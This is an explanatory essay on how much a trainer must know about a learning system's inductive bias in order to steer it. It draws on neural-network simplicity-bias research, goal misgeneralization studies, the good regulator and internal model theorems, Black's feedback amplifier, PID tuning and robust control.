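# Does steering a learning system require a complete model of its priors? Lessons from control engineering, breeding and medicine

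## What it means to steer a learner, and what its prior is

A learning system, such as a spam filter, a language model or an animal in training, gets its behaviour from examples or experience rather than explicit instructions. Steering it means choosing its inputs, its training data or the rule for keeping some versions and discarding others, so that it comes to behave as intended. But the examples never settle every case. A spam filter, for instance, will also have to sort messages unlike any in its training set. A learner's prior, which machine learning researchers also call its inductive bias, is what it tends to conclude where the training data leave the matter open.

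People disagree about how much of that prior a person must know to steer the learner. A complete model would let them predict what the system will do under any input or training data. Some think a powerful system requires a nearly complete model, because training corrects only the behaviour the trainer sees, and the prior determines the rest. Others answer that people have long controlled things they only partly understood, such as amplifiers and livestock, and that partial knowledge is enough when combined with measurement and correction.

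### How training works, and what it leaves open

AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, gives the example of someone who logs their energy level for a few days, joins the points with straight lines, and extends the outermost lines past the edges of the chart. The lines fit reasonably well between the logged points, but beyond them they rise or fall for ever, although real energy goes up and down. More logging improves the fit within the logged period but not outside it, where the error comes from the decision to use straight lines.

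A neural network is a long formula with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists the four ingredients of training one: an architecture (the shape of the formula), a dataset, a loss (a score for how badly the network does on that dataset), and a learning rule. The parameters start at random values. The network computes its outputs for some training examples, and the loss measures how far these are from the right answers. Only examples in the dataset count toward the loss. Calculus then gives the gradient, which shows for each parameter whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. The learning rule moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure, called gradient descent, is often repeated millions of times.

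Many different functions can fit the same training data. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that label each of the 128 possible strings of seven zeros and ones as 0 or 1. If a network trains on 64 of these strings and labels them all correctly, the other 64 can still have any labels, so 2⁶⁴, or about 20 billion billion, functions fit the training data perfectly. A learner that picked one of these functions at random would do no better than guessing on the unseen strings. Trained networks do far better than that when the true pattern is fairly simple.

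A well-known 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that networks can express many of those functions. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) recount in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Zhang's team replaced the labels in a standard image collection with random ones, and ordinary networks still fitted them almost perfectly. Given the true labels, the same networks also classified new images well. Since they can fit nonsense but settle on something sensible when given real data, they must prefer some of the functions that fit over others.

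Mingard and colleagues define that preference exactly. The prior probability of a function is the chance that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes it. Bayes' rule, in its simplest form, then eliminates every function that disagrees with the training data and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual learning rule, does not draw parameters at random, but *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compared the two procedures and found that, to a first approximation, they reached the same functions with the same probabilities.

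### Red squares

Suppose a trainer wants a network to pick out squares, but every positive example in the training set is a red square. Two rules fit these examples, "red" and "square". Suppose also that the network's prior puts nine times as much weight on "red" as on "square".

More red squares don't change the odds, because both rules give the same answer on every one. After a million red squares, the odds are still 9 to 1 in favor of the wrong rule, even though the training score looks excellent.

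Now add an item on which the rules disagree, such as a blue square, and suppose that labels are right 90% of the time. If "square" is the true rule, the chance that a blue square carries the label "yes" is 0.9. If "red" is the true rule, the chance is 0.1. A "yes" therefore shifts the odds ninefold towards "square". After *n* such items the odds for "square" are

(1/9) × 9ⁿ.

One item makes the odds even, two make them 9 to 1 for "square", and three make them 81 to 1. (About one separating item in ten will carry a wrong label and push the odds ninefold back, so a careful trainer adds a few spare ones.)

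To do this, the trainer had to know that colour was the feature that distinguished the rules, and roughly how strong the prior was. A rough estimate is enough because the number of items needed grows only with the logarithm of the odds. If the odds for "red" had been 900 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, a hundredfold error, the trainer would have needed about two more items. The trainer did not need to know how the learner weighs texture against size, or how it would classify a triangle.

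The method fails in two situations. In the first, the learner gives the right rule zero weight, which stays zero however many times it is multiplied by nine. The straight-line chart is an example, since no log, however long, will make it predict energy that keeps fluctuating past the last entry. In the second, the trainer never thinks of the feature that matters.

Unnoticed features have affected what real systems learn. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained software agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Most chose the gem, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line. The agents received each image as separate red, green and blue channels, yellow is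 red plus green, and much of the behaviour depended on which channel an agent had happened to use to detect its target. A trainer thinking in terms of colour and shape would have been asking about the wrong features. The hundred agents in each comparison differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting parameters and the sequence of training mazes. Even a full account of what a training procedure tends to produce might therefore not determine the result of a single run.

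The odds calculation is also too generous because it assumes that the learner uses all the evidence, whereas real training stops when the score is good enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner of a maze. If the cheese is rarely elsewhere, a mouse that always runs to the corner gets a nearly perfect score, so training does little to change its behavior. For standard training to teach the intended goal, mazes that distinguished it from the simpler alternative had to make up about 10% of the total in two of the three environments tested, and about 1% in the third. The result depended on their share of the training data, whereas the red-square calculation includes only their number.

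The same researchers offer a partial remedy for the feature nobody thought of. They let a second program choose the training mazes, favouring those in which the mouse fell furthest short of the best achievable score. These tend to be the mazes that separate the intended goal from the mistaken one, so nobody has to name the mistaken goal in advance. In the experiment with cheese in the corner, all versions of the method worked when only 1% of the underlying mazes separated the two goals. The method still needs a way to produce these rare mazes and a reward that is reliable in them. One version did worse than ordinary training where the program estimated the best achievable score badly.

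### What is known about the priors of neural networks

The best-supported finding is a bias towards simple functions. In the seven-bit experiments, Mingard and colleagues drew random parameters a hundred million times and recorded the function each draw produced. They estimated each function's complexity by how far its table of outputs could be compressed. Each extra bit of complexity roughly halved a function's probability. Since the number of functions roughly doubles with each bit, the two effects cancel, and the network can reach complex functions without them dominating. Multiplying this prior by the fit to the data gave a good prediction of the complexity of the functions learned in real training.

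They also varied the prior, which makes the evidence stronger than a correlation. Widening the spread of the starting parameters in one type of network weakened the simplicity bias, and performance on simple targets fell markedly. Yet the weakened network's simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as its average function, so someone who knew only that networks prefer simple functions could not have told which network would perform better. The researchers saw the same pattern on two standard image collections, though these systems were too large for the full calculation.

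*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) collects similar evidence for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. It reports that they are more biased towards simplicity than LSTMs, an older type of language network. It also reports that the choice of activation function, the small nonlinear step repeated throughout a network, can strengthen or weaken the bias.

A preference for simple rules can help or hurt a learner. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, built something close to the red-square problem out of handwritten digits. The network had to judge whether a digit was above or below five, and the digit's colour gave a simple but unreliable hint. In their theory, a rule's score is the number of bits needed to describe it, plus more bits for each example it predicts imperfectly, and lower is better. Colour takes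 fewer bits to describe than shape, so it wins on small datasets, but shape wins on large ones. More data helps here because the colour hint is sometimes wrong, so ordinary examples can show that shape is the better rule. Across their configurations, the dataset sizes at which networks switched from one feature to another correlated at 0.976 with the sizes the theory predicted. In a second set-up, the images also carried watermarks that were complicated to learn but highly predictive. There, more data eventually led the network to rely on the watermark instead of the digit's shape, which would make it fail in a new setting.

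Sterkenburg and his co-authors doubt that "simplicity" explains as much as it seems to. Classical theory has theorems linking good generalization, meaning performance on new data, to the simplicity of a whole class of functions. Newer accounts rely on the simplicity of the single function that a network ends up with, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for that. How simple a function is also depends on the language used to describe it, since a change of encoding can make a short description long. This criticism seems right. The seven-bit experiments measured a regularity in particular networks, which is not enough to infer that an untested network will choose whatever rule a human finds simple.

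Choosing a prior for a purpose is harder still. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, trained more than 6,000 small language models, replacing the usual activation functions with curves tuned to particular kinds of text. The tuned models did better on all seven datasets, but those tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard design on ordinary language. They write that matching a training method to a dataset still "largely relies on trial and error", and that researchers lack descriptors precise enough to compare two architectures without running them.

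### Grades of partial knowledge

A trainer's knowledge of a learner's prior can range from nothing to a complete model. The trainer may know only that two rules differ on some feature, or may also know which rule the learner favours, or a bound on how strongly the learner favours it. A measured correlation gives more information, and the digit experiments provide a law that works within one family of tasks.

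A language model's prior changes during training, so the trainer also has to keep track of it. Developers first train the model on a huge body of text (pretraining) and then on a smaller, chosen set (fine-tuning), so fine-tuning starts from the prior that pretraining left. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) used sentences that fitted a grammatical rule and a superficial one equally well, and concluded that models can acquire a helpful preference from pretraining, but only from abundant data. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports a 2021 result by Lovering and colleagues, who could predict a feature's influence from how easily it can be extracted from the pretrained model and how much evidence fine-tuning supplies for it. These two quantities correspond closely to the prior odds and the separating items of the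 red-square example.

The knowledge available about a model's values is weaker. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on one value at a time from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its models, and measured how adherence to the other values shifted. They also tested whether those shifts could be predicted before training. Predictions from comparing written descriptions of the values were close to useless, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Comparing the model's internal activity as it applied the values gave 0.45, against a ceiling of about 0.89 for methods of this type. A developer could use the second method to decide which side effects to test for first, but could hardly skip the tests.

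### Three standards of success

Whether partial knowledge is enough depends on what counts as success, and the answer may differ between three standards.

The most modest aim is to keep the system's behaviour within stated limits under the conditions in which people use and check it. For the sorter of squares, this might mean at most five mistakes in a hundred on items like those already tested. A handful of blue squares and a rough idea of the prior may well be enough to achieve this.

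Getting the best possible behaviour is harder, because the trainer must show that no other choice of data or design would have done better. In the study of tuned activation functions, for example, standard transformers worked well on every kind of text, but on each kind a modified version did better.

Assurance about conditions never tested is a separate problem. Odds of 81 to 1 for "square" over "red" do not rule out a third rule that nobody considered and that agrees with "square" on every item so far. Good average performance is not enough either, because assurance often depends on the worst case. The theory of deep learning that Simon and colleagues see emerging favours accurate predictions of the average case over rigorous bounds on the worst case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do prove a worst-case guarantee for their maze method. If a policy nearly minimizes its worst shortfall, it will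 score close to the best possible under any mix of mazes. The proof assumes that training finds such a policy, which theirs did not always do, and it covers only the space of mazes specified beforehand.

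## The good regulator theorem and whether a controller must contain a model

The good regulator theorem proves much less than its title suggests, though it appears to settle the dispute in favour of those who demand a complete model. Conant and Ashby (1970) published it in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, a paper in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. They wrote that their result changes model-making "from optional to compulsory" for anyone who wants to regulate a complex system. Psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists have cited it as proof that a good controller needs an internal model. If they were right, trainers without a model of their learner would have little hope of steering it well. The sounder results that followed do require models, but of rather specific things.

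### The theorem step by step

The set-up has three variables. *S* is the state of the system, which varies at random with fixed probabilities. *R* is the regulator's action. *Z* is the outcome, which *S* and *R* determine by a fixed rule. A regulator is defined by the probability that it takes each action in each state.

Conant and Ashby considered several measures of success, including whether the outcome falls within a set of good ones, and chose entropy:

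H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as outcomes become more varied. It also applies to outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl. By this definition, the best regulator makes H(Z) as small as possible.

Take a room with a heater, where half of all days are cold and half are mild.

| | Heater on | Heater off |
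|---|---|---|
| Cold day | comfortable | chilly |
| Mild day | stuffy | comfortable |

A regulator that tosses a coin every morning to decide whether to heat the room keeps it comfortable half the time, but leaves it chilly a quarter of the time and stuffy a quarter of the time, so the entropy is 1.5 bits. A better regulator always heats on cold days and tosses the coin only on mild ones. The room is then comfortable three quarters of the time and stuffy a quarter of the time, which lowers the entropy to 0.81 bits.

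The proof begins by showing that this second regulator cannot be optimal. It produces two different outcomes on mild days. Making two probabilities more unequal while keeping their sum the same always lowers entropy, so the regulator can improve by shifting some probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one. If it leaves the heater off on 60% of mild days instead of 50%, the entropy falls to 0.72 bits, and at 100% it reaches zero. The same argument applies to any regulator that allows two different outcomes from one state, so under an optimal regulator each state leads to only one outcome.

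A regulator may still have several equally good actions for the same state. If the room had two identical heaters, a regulator could toss a coin to choose between them on cold days without affecting the entropy. Conant and Ashby regard such randomness as needless complexity and remove it by always using the same one of the equivalent actions. Each state then has exactly one action, so R = h(S) for some function h. In the example, h is "on when cold, off when mild". They call the regulator a model of the system because h maps the system's states to the regulator's actions. They also concede that more complicated regulators can do equally well without being models, so even the "every" in their title is too strong.

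### Why a function of the state may not be a model

A function that ignores its input can still meet the theorem's standard for a model. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golfer on a green sloped so that every putt goes in. The golfer always holds the putter at 63 degrees, which is a perfectly good regulator. A constant counts as a function of where the hole is, so by the theorem's standard the putter's angle models the hole's position, even though nobody could learn anything about the hole from the angle.

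Using entropy causes a further problem, because it measures only how predictable the outcome is. Suppose the heater in the example has a third setting that brings the room to 40 °C in any weather. A regulator that always uses that setting has an entropy of zero and counts as optimal, although the room is unbearable. Thobani mentions a possible defence, that Conant and Ashby may have thought the hard part was confining the outcome to a narrow range, with the location of the range a matter of choice. That is a fair reading of their aim, but the theorem itself does not require the outcome to be one that anyone wants.

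The mathematician John Baez tried to work through the paper in 2016 and got stuck. He complained that it used basic notation in non-standard ways and never clearly stated its hypotheses and conclusion, so he proved his own guess at its core. John Wentworth, a researcher on AI alignment, went further in 2021 and called the title's claim false under the usual meaning of "making a model". Because the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, a device that simply copies its input to its output would count as a model.

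Real controllers usually have to work from indirect evidence, such as a thermometer reading. Wentworth showed that the argument still holds if the evidence is enough to determine the state. But it then proves only that the best simple regulator *behaves like* one that first works out the state and then acts on it. A table listing an action for every thermometer reading could produce the same behavior without working out the state.

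Wentworth's repaired theorem adds a delay and a choice of tasks. The regulator first receives some evidence, X, and may keep a summary of it, M. It later receives a second input, Y, which determines the task, and then acts. For example, a caretaker might read a weather report in the morning, write a note, throw the report away and learn in the afternoon which job to do. If the only possible job is lighting the stove, the note can be "cold" or "not cold". If the job might also be wrapping the pipes or watering the garden, each with its own threshold, the note has to contain more information.

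The theorem assumes that the regulator performs optimally on every task and that M holds no more information than this requires. It also assumes that the tasks are varied enough that, whenever two pieces of evidence support different beliefs about the system, at least one task requires different actions. M must then distinguish the two pieces of evidence, or the regulator would fail that task. When two pieces of evidence support the same beliefs, distinguishing them would waste space. M therefore encodes exactly the probabilities of the system's possible states given the evidence, which makes it a model of the system. The regulator needs this model because it must handle many possible tasks with limited memory. A regulator with one fixed job may not need anything like it.

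### The internal model principle

Feedback means measuring the result and correcting the error. Conant and Ashby called this regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior". For example, the temperature centre in a cow's brain responds only after the blood has cooled, whereas nerves in the skin can detect icy air and trigger a response before any cooling occurs. Control engineers still rely on feedback, and they have their own theorem about models, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in 1976.

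A car's cruise control shows what it requires. Let x be the car's speed, u the throttle, r the target speed and e = r − x the error. A crude description of the car is

dx/dt = −ax + bu,

where a stands for drag and b for the strength of the engine. The simplest controller sets the throttle in proportion to the error, u = Ke. The car then settles at a speed where the remaining error is ar/(a + bK). If a and b are both 1 and K is 9, the car ends up 10% below its target. Raising K to 99 cuts the shortfall to 1%, but no finite K removes it.

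If the throttle instead follows the accumulated error, so that du/dt = ke, it stops changing only when the error is zero, and the car can settle only at the target. In this simple description it does settle there for any positive values of a, b and k, so the designer doesn't have to measure the drag or the engine. A steady headwind doesn't change where the car settles, because the throttle keeps adjusting until it cancels the wind.

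Engineers call the accumulating part an integrator, and it is the internal model. When the error is zero its output stays constant, just as the target does. A target that swung up and down would need a component that could swing at the same frequency on its own. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, states the general idea informally: a good controller includes a model of the dynamics that generate the signals it has to track. The principle does not require a model of the plant, which here is the car. (How little a designer must know about the plant in advance is a question with theorems of its own.)

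Wonham also proves a version that does not depend on linear equations. It assumes that the whole system settles into a pattern set by the outside signal, that tracking eventually becomes perfect, that the signal leaves a distinguishable trace in the controller, and that only errors drive the controller from outside. Once tracking is perfect, there are no errors, so the controller must keep in step with the signal without outside input. Its own states must therefore faithfully copy the signal's dynamics. If tracking has to stay perfect when the system's parameters shift, the controller needs error feedback as well as the model.

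This notion of a model is stricter than Conant and Ashby's, since a constant cannot mirror a changing signal. Thobani argues that it is still too loose. He describes a case in which the spring in a bicycle's suspension, which shortens and lengthens with the height of the ground, meets all the formal conditions. But the spring predicts nothing, and it has information about the ground only while the ground is pushing on it. Thobani concludes that a genuine model must make predictions that some agent can use. This is a good objection to citing the principle as evidence about brains, but it doesn't affect the engineering result, because a cruise control without an integrator does miss its target.

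For steering, the most important word is "perfect", because the principle applies only when the error must be exactly zero. A driver who accepts being within 1% of the target can use the proportional controller with a high K and no internal model. The principle therefore does not apply to the most modest standard of success, which is keeping behaviour within bounds.

### What recent theorems prove about agents

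Two results from 2025 revive the idea that competent agents have models, and they use the word quite differently.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) begins with an agent and an environment that affect each other in steps. An observer picks out a set of good states, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good joint states that the pair never leaves once inside. The paper proves that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment, updating them consistently in response to its sensors, and acting so that, according to those beliefs, its goal remains satisfied.

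If the collection pairs the thermostat's "on" state with room temperatures from 19 to 22 °C, the observer reads "on" as the belief that the room is in that range. Because the thermostat's state and the room's temperature always form a pair in the collection, the belief attributed to the thermostat's next state will also be true.

The theorem holds for every good regulator because its definition of a model is very broad. Under this definition, even a doorstop has a model. It has only one state, and the observer attributes to it one unchanging belief, that the door is in one of the positions from which it will stay open. A detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects also has a model, with beliefs that change a great deal. Virgo and colleagues accept both cases, and they reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion from the theorem that a designer should start by building a model.

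A more demanding result comes from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025). The phrase "world model" has many uses, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that such a model need capture only the properties that matter for its purpose. The 2025 paper defines it precisely as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, for every combination of the three.

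Their agent receives a goal made up of sub-goals to reach in order, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. The agent counts as competent up to depth n if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Its behaviour alone then determines an estimate of each P with an error no larger than

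√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For a transition with a probability of 0.7 and an agent that gets within 10% of the best possible success rate, the error is at most about 0.10 at depth 51 and 0.05 at depth 201.

An experimenter can extract a probability from the agent's choices. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes. The experimenter offers the agent two ways to succeed over 100 pushes: the door opens at most r times, or more than r times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. A good agent chooses "more" when r is low and "at most" when r is high. It switches near r = 70, so the experimenter can estimate the probability from the switching point. An agent that switched far from 70 would fail too often to count as competent.

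The theorem assumes a finite world with fixed probabilities, in which every state is reachable from every other and the agent sees the whole state. Even then, an agent can remain ignorant of rare events. Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because perfect performance on those goals reveals nothing about the probabilities. They claim only that the information exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent plans with it.

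They tested the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. All their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's main assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that the finding can hold even when the theorem's assumption is violated, at least in small worlds.

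*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and to agents that see only part of the state. The second extension defines goals by the true state of the world, which the agent may be unable to see, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it has done so. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

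### Who is the regulator?

These theorems place the model inside the controller. When people train a network, the trainers and their procedure are the controller, since they choose the data, measure the results and make corrections, and the network is the system under control. A proof that capable agents model their environments is therefore about what a trained network knows, and does not directly imply that the trainers need a model of the network.

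One can still apply Conant and Ashby's theorem by treating the trainers as the regulator and the learner's prior as the system's state. The best choice of training data would then be a function of the prior, but that function can be a constant. For example, some learners might favour "red" over "square" by 9 to 1, while others favour "square" by 9 to 1. Three correctly labelled blue squares bring the first kind of learner to 81 to 1 for "square" and the second to 6,561 to 1. The same data work for both, so the trainers need not find out which kind they have. They do need to know that colour and shape are the rival features, which is a model of a sort, though a very partial one.

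The theorem of Richens and colleagues gives more support to those who demand a model. Under its assumptions, trainers who could bring a learner to any of a wide range of dispositions, in any order and with nearly the best possible success, would make choices that encode an accurate account of how the learner responds to each step of training. Developers usually want only a few dispositions in one learner, and the theorem does not cover that narrower aim. The account also would not have to exist before training began. Conant and Ashby allowed that a model might develop as the regulator improved.

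Applied to the learner instead, the theorem offers trainers a possible tool. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting world models from capable agents to check whether their plans are safe. The extraction works because the experimenter sets the agent's goal and can then infer its knowledge from its choices. Trainers who worry about dispositions have the reverse problem of inferring which goal the learner has acquired. Inferring a goal from behaviour also requires a model of the world, and even an optimal agent's behaviour fully determines its goal only if the observer sees it in several environments. Trainers who want assurance about untested conditions have not seen the learner in the environments that concern them.

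## The feedback amplifier and robust control

In 1927 Harold Black, an engineer in the Bell telephone system, worked out how to build a precise amplifier from parts that he could neither keep steady nor predict exactly. His invention is a classic example of controlling something without a good model of it, and it also shows what a designer still needs to know.

### Black's amplifier

A telephone signal fades as it travels along a cable, so a long line needs many amplifiers in a row. The gain of a vacuum-tube amplifier, the factor by which it multiplies the signal, drifted with its battery voltage. The tubes also distorted the signal slightly, which made conversations sharing an amplifier interfere with one another. According to the introduction to ETHW's interview *Oral-History:Harold S. Black*, Black first tried to develop a better tube and failed. He then kept the existing tube and corrected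 its output. According to *Scanning the Past*, he wrote the first design and its equations on a blank page of his *New York Times* and had a witness sign it at work.

His idea was to build an amplifier with far more gain than the job needed and to subtract a small fraction of the output from the input. Let A be the gain of the amplifier alone, β the fraction fed back, x the input and y the output. The amplifier then receives x − βy, so

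y = A(x − βy).

Collecting the terms in y gives the gain of the whole loop:

y/x = A/(1 + Aβ).

When Aβ is much larger than 1, A nearly cancels and the result is close to 1/β. The table shows what happens when A or β changes.

| Amplifier gain A | Feedback fraction β | Gain of the whole loop |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 99.90 |
| 50,000 | 0.01 | 99.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.0101 | 98.91 |

Halving A changes the result by a tenth of a percent. In general, the feedback divides a small relative error in A by 1 + Aβ, which is about 1,000 here. The drawback is that an amplifier able to multiply a signal by 100,000 multiplies it by only 100.

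*Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers* (Black, 1934) describes amplifiers with 40 decibels of surplus gain, a factor of 100 in voltage. When their supply rose from 240 to 260 volts, their gain varied by less than 0.01 decibels, compared with about 0.7 for a conventional amplifier of similar size. In a trial at Morristown, New Jersey, a signal passed through seventy of these amplifiers in turn. If seventy conventional amplifiers had all drifted by 0.7 decibels in the same direction, the power at the far end would have changed almost 80,000-fold. With a drift of 0.01 decibels each, it would have changed by about 17%. The feedback also cut the energy of the unwanted frequencies by a factor of 10,000. The control theorist Karl Johan Åström writes in *The Feedback Amplifier* that feedback can "make good systems from bad components".

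### What the designer still has to know

Black had to know whether raising the input raises or lowers the output, but he did not need a theory of the vacuum tube or an exact value for A. If the loop adds the returning signal instead of subtracting it, a disturbance comes back a thousand times larger when Aβ is 1,000, and it grows until the amplifier reaches its maximum output.

The feedback path also has to be accurate. In the last row of the table, β is 1% too high and the result is about 1% too low. More gain won't correct this error, because the loop uses the signal from the feedback path to correct the output. Black could accept this dependence because his feedback path was a passive network, with no tubes to drift. He also made use of it. By giving the feedback path the right response to each frequency, he produced an amplifier whose gain varied with frequency in the same way as the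 loss of a telephone cable. When people train a learner, the score takes the place of β. If graders prefer confident answers to correct ones, stronger training will make the learner more reliably confident, whether or not it is correct.

Delay limits how strong the correction can be. Suppose a signal takes a thousandth of a second to travel round the loop. A disturbance that rises and falls 500 times a second will have reversed by the time the correction arrives, so the correction reinforces it. The disturbance still dies away if the loop halves signals of that frequency on each trip, but if the loop doubles them, the disturbance grows and the loop oscillates by itself, which telephone engineers called "singing".

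The cruise control described earlier had no delay, so its designer could raise K without limit. If the throttle instead acts one second late, any K above about 16.4 makes the car's speed swing more and more widely (with a and b still equal to 1 and time counted in units of ten seconds). This rules out the earlier setting of K = 99, and the controller can no longer bring the shortfall from the target speed below about 6%.

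Black warned that singing usually occurs outside the range of frequencies for which the amplifier is built. Designers therefore had to control the phase shift (how far the returning wave lags, measured as an angle) over a wide band above and below that range. One of his amplifiers carried signals between 4,000 and 40,000 cycles a second, and someone who studied it only within that range would have missed the frequencies where it was most likely to fail.

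At first he suspected that a loop would oscillate whenever a wave came back in step with itself and at least as strong as before. Experiments suggested a more complicated rule, and he took the problem to Harry Nyquist, who published an exact criterion in 1932. To apply it, an engineer plots the strength and phase of a signal after one trip round the loop, for every frequency, and checks whether the curve encloses the point that represents a wave returning unchanged. The engineer can measure the curve on the amplifier itself, so the criterion doesn't require a theory of how the tubes work.

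Engineers use the curve's distance from the critical point to measure safety margins. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's strength can rise before the loop becomes unstable, and the phase margin is how much lag can be added before it does. The car with the late throttle has a gain margin of about 1.8 when K is 9.

Testing one margin at a time can overstate a loop's robustness. The lecture slides *MIMO Shaping with Uncertainty* analyse a loop that stays stable until either its gain rises sixfold or its lag grows by 53 degrees. Yet a 1.8-fold rise in gain together with 36 degrees of extra lag brings it to the edge of oscillation. Engineers now also compute disk margins, which allow for both changes at once.

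### PID controllers and tuning by experiment

Most industrial controllers use a formula with three terms:

u = K [ e + (1/Tᵢ) ∫ e dt + T_d de/dt ].

Here e is the error, u is the controller's output, and PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative. Guo (2019), in *Feedback and Uncertainty*, describes the three terms as responses to the present, past and future error. The derivative term responds to future error because the rate of change shows where the error is heading. The integral term is the integrator that let the cruise control reach its target exactly. Nicolas Minorsky first combined the three terms in 1922, to steer ships for the US Navy.

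In *Optimum Settings for Automatic Controllers* (1942), J. G. Ziegler and N. B. Nichols published a method for choosing K, Tᵢ and T_d. An operator switches off the integral and derivative terms and raises K until the plant oscillates with constant amplitude. The operator notes this gain, Kᵤ, and the period of the oscillation, Tᵤ. The course page *Ziegler–Nichols Tuning (Closed-Loop / Ultimate Gain Method)* gives the rule as K = 0.6Kᵤ, Tᵢ = Tᵤ/2 and T_d = Tᵤ/8.

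For the car with the late throttle, the test gives a Kᵤ of about 16.4 and a period of about 3.9 seconds. The settings are therefore K = 9.8, Tᵢ = 1.9 seconds and T_d = 0.5 seconds. They keep the loop stable with a gain margin of about 1.8, and the integral term removes the shortfall. The operator gets these settings without learning the car's drag, engine strength or throttle delay.

The rule aims for oscillations in which each swing is about a quarter the size of the one before. *Quantitative PID Tuning Procedures* points out that Ziegler and Nichols warned that this does not suit every application. The test also takes the plant to the edge of instability. That may be acceptable for a tank of warm water, where the operator can turn the gain back down, but it would be reckless in a passenger aircraft.

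Hägglund and Guzmán estimate in *Give us PID controllers and we can control the world* that PID accounts for more than 90% of industrial control. Guo puts the figure above 95% for process industries such as refining, and adds that engineers believe many of these loops are badly tuned. *Industry engagement with control research* (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2018 survey in which 66 members of an international committee on industrial control rated various methods. Of these members, 91% said PID had a high impact in practice, but only 26% said the same of robust control and 18% of adaptive control, in which controllers retune themselves as they run. The survey measured the opinions of a small group, and Samad and colleagues suspect that even specialists don't know of many successful applications of the newer methods.

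Wide use does not prove that PID gives the best possible behaviour. Hägglund and Guzmán, who advocate PID, call it close to optimal for most linear processes. They cite a comparison on 124 processes in which far more complex controllers, under reasonable robustness requirements, never reduced PID's accumulated error by more than 50%. In an expensive process, a reduction of nearly half would still be worth having. Their evidence on plants with long delays is more persuasive. Controllers that use a model to compensate for the delay can beat PID if the model is accurate, but PID does better in most cases once the loop must also tolerate reasonable errors in the model.

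Industry does use detailed models where they are worthwhile. Model-predictive control repeatedly uses a model to calculate the best sequence of future actions. In the same survey, 62% of respondents said it already had a high impact, and 85% expected it to have one in future, a higher share than for PID. Hägglund and Guzmán recommend using it to choose targets for a whole plant and using PID controllers to keep each pump and valve on target. The model helps the plant run efficiently, while simple feedback handles the fast corrections that don't need a model.

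### Replacing an exact model with a bound on its error

Robust control offers a guarantee based on partial knowledge. The designer starts with an approximate model of the system to be controlled and states how wrong the model might be at each frequency. The controller must then work for every system within those error bounds.

Let L be the effect of one trip round the loop, which was Aβ in Black's amplifier. Two quantities describe the closed loop:

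S = 1/(1 + L) and T = L/(1 + L).

The sensitivity, S, is the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance. The complementary sensitivity, T, is the closed-loop response, the proportion of a commanded change that appears in the output. S and T always add up to 1.

Suppose the real plant equals the model multiplied by (1 + Δ), where Δ is the relative error. The loop is on the edge of instability when 1 + L(1 + Δ) is zero at some frequency. A little algebra splits this expression in two:

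1 + L(1 + Δ) = (1 + L)(1 + TΔ).

The designer has already made the loop stable for the model, so 1 + L is not zero. The other factor cannot be zero if

|T| × |Δ| < 1

at every frequency. Engineers call this the small-gain condition. A signal that passes through the model's error and back round the loop returns smaller than it started, so it dies away.

If T peaks at 1.25, the loop tolerates any relative error below 1/1.25, or 80%. At each frequency, the real plant could respond with anything from just over 0.2 to just under 1.8 times the modelled strength. Or it could respond at the modelled strength but lag by up to about 47 degrees more than predicted. Combinations of the two are also safe if the total error stays below 80%. The guarantee assumes that the plant is linear and has no source of instability missing from the model.

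A delay missing from the model makes almost no difference to slow signals, but it reverses faster ones, a relative error of 200%. To satisfy the condition for these faster signals, the designer has to keep T below one half, so the loop must respond to them only weakly. A designer can therefore handle a poorly understood part of the plant's behaviour by making the controller less active there, without modelling it in detail.

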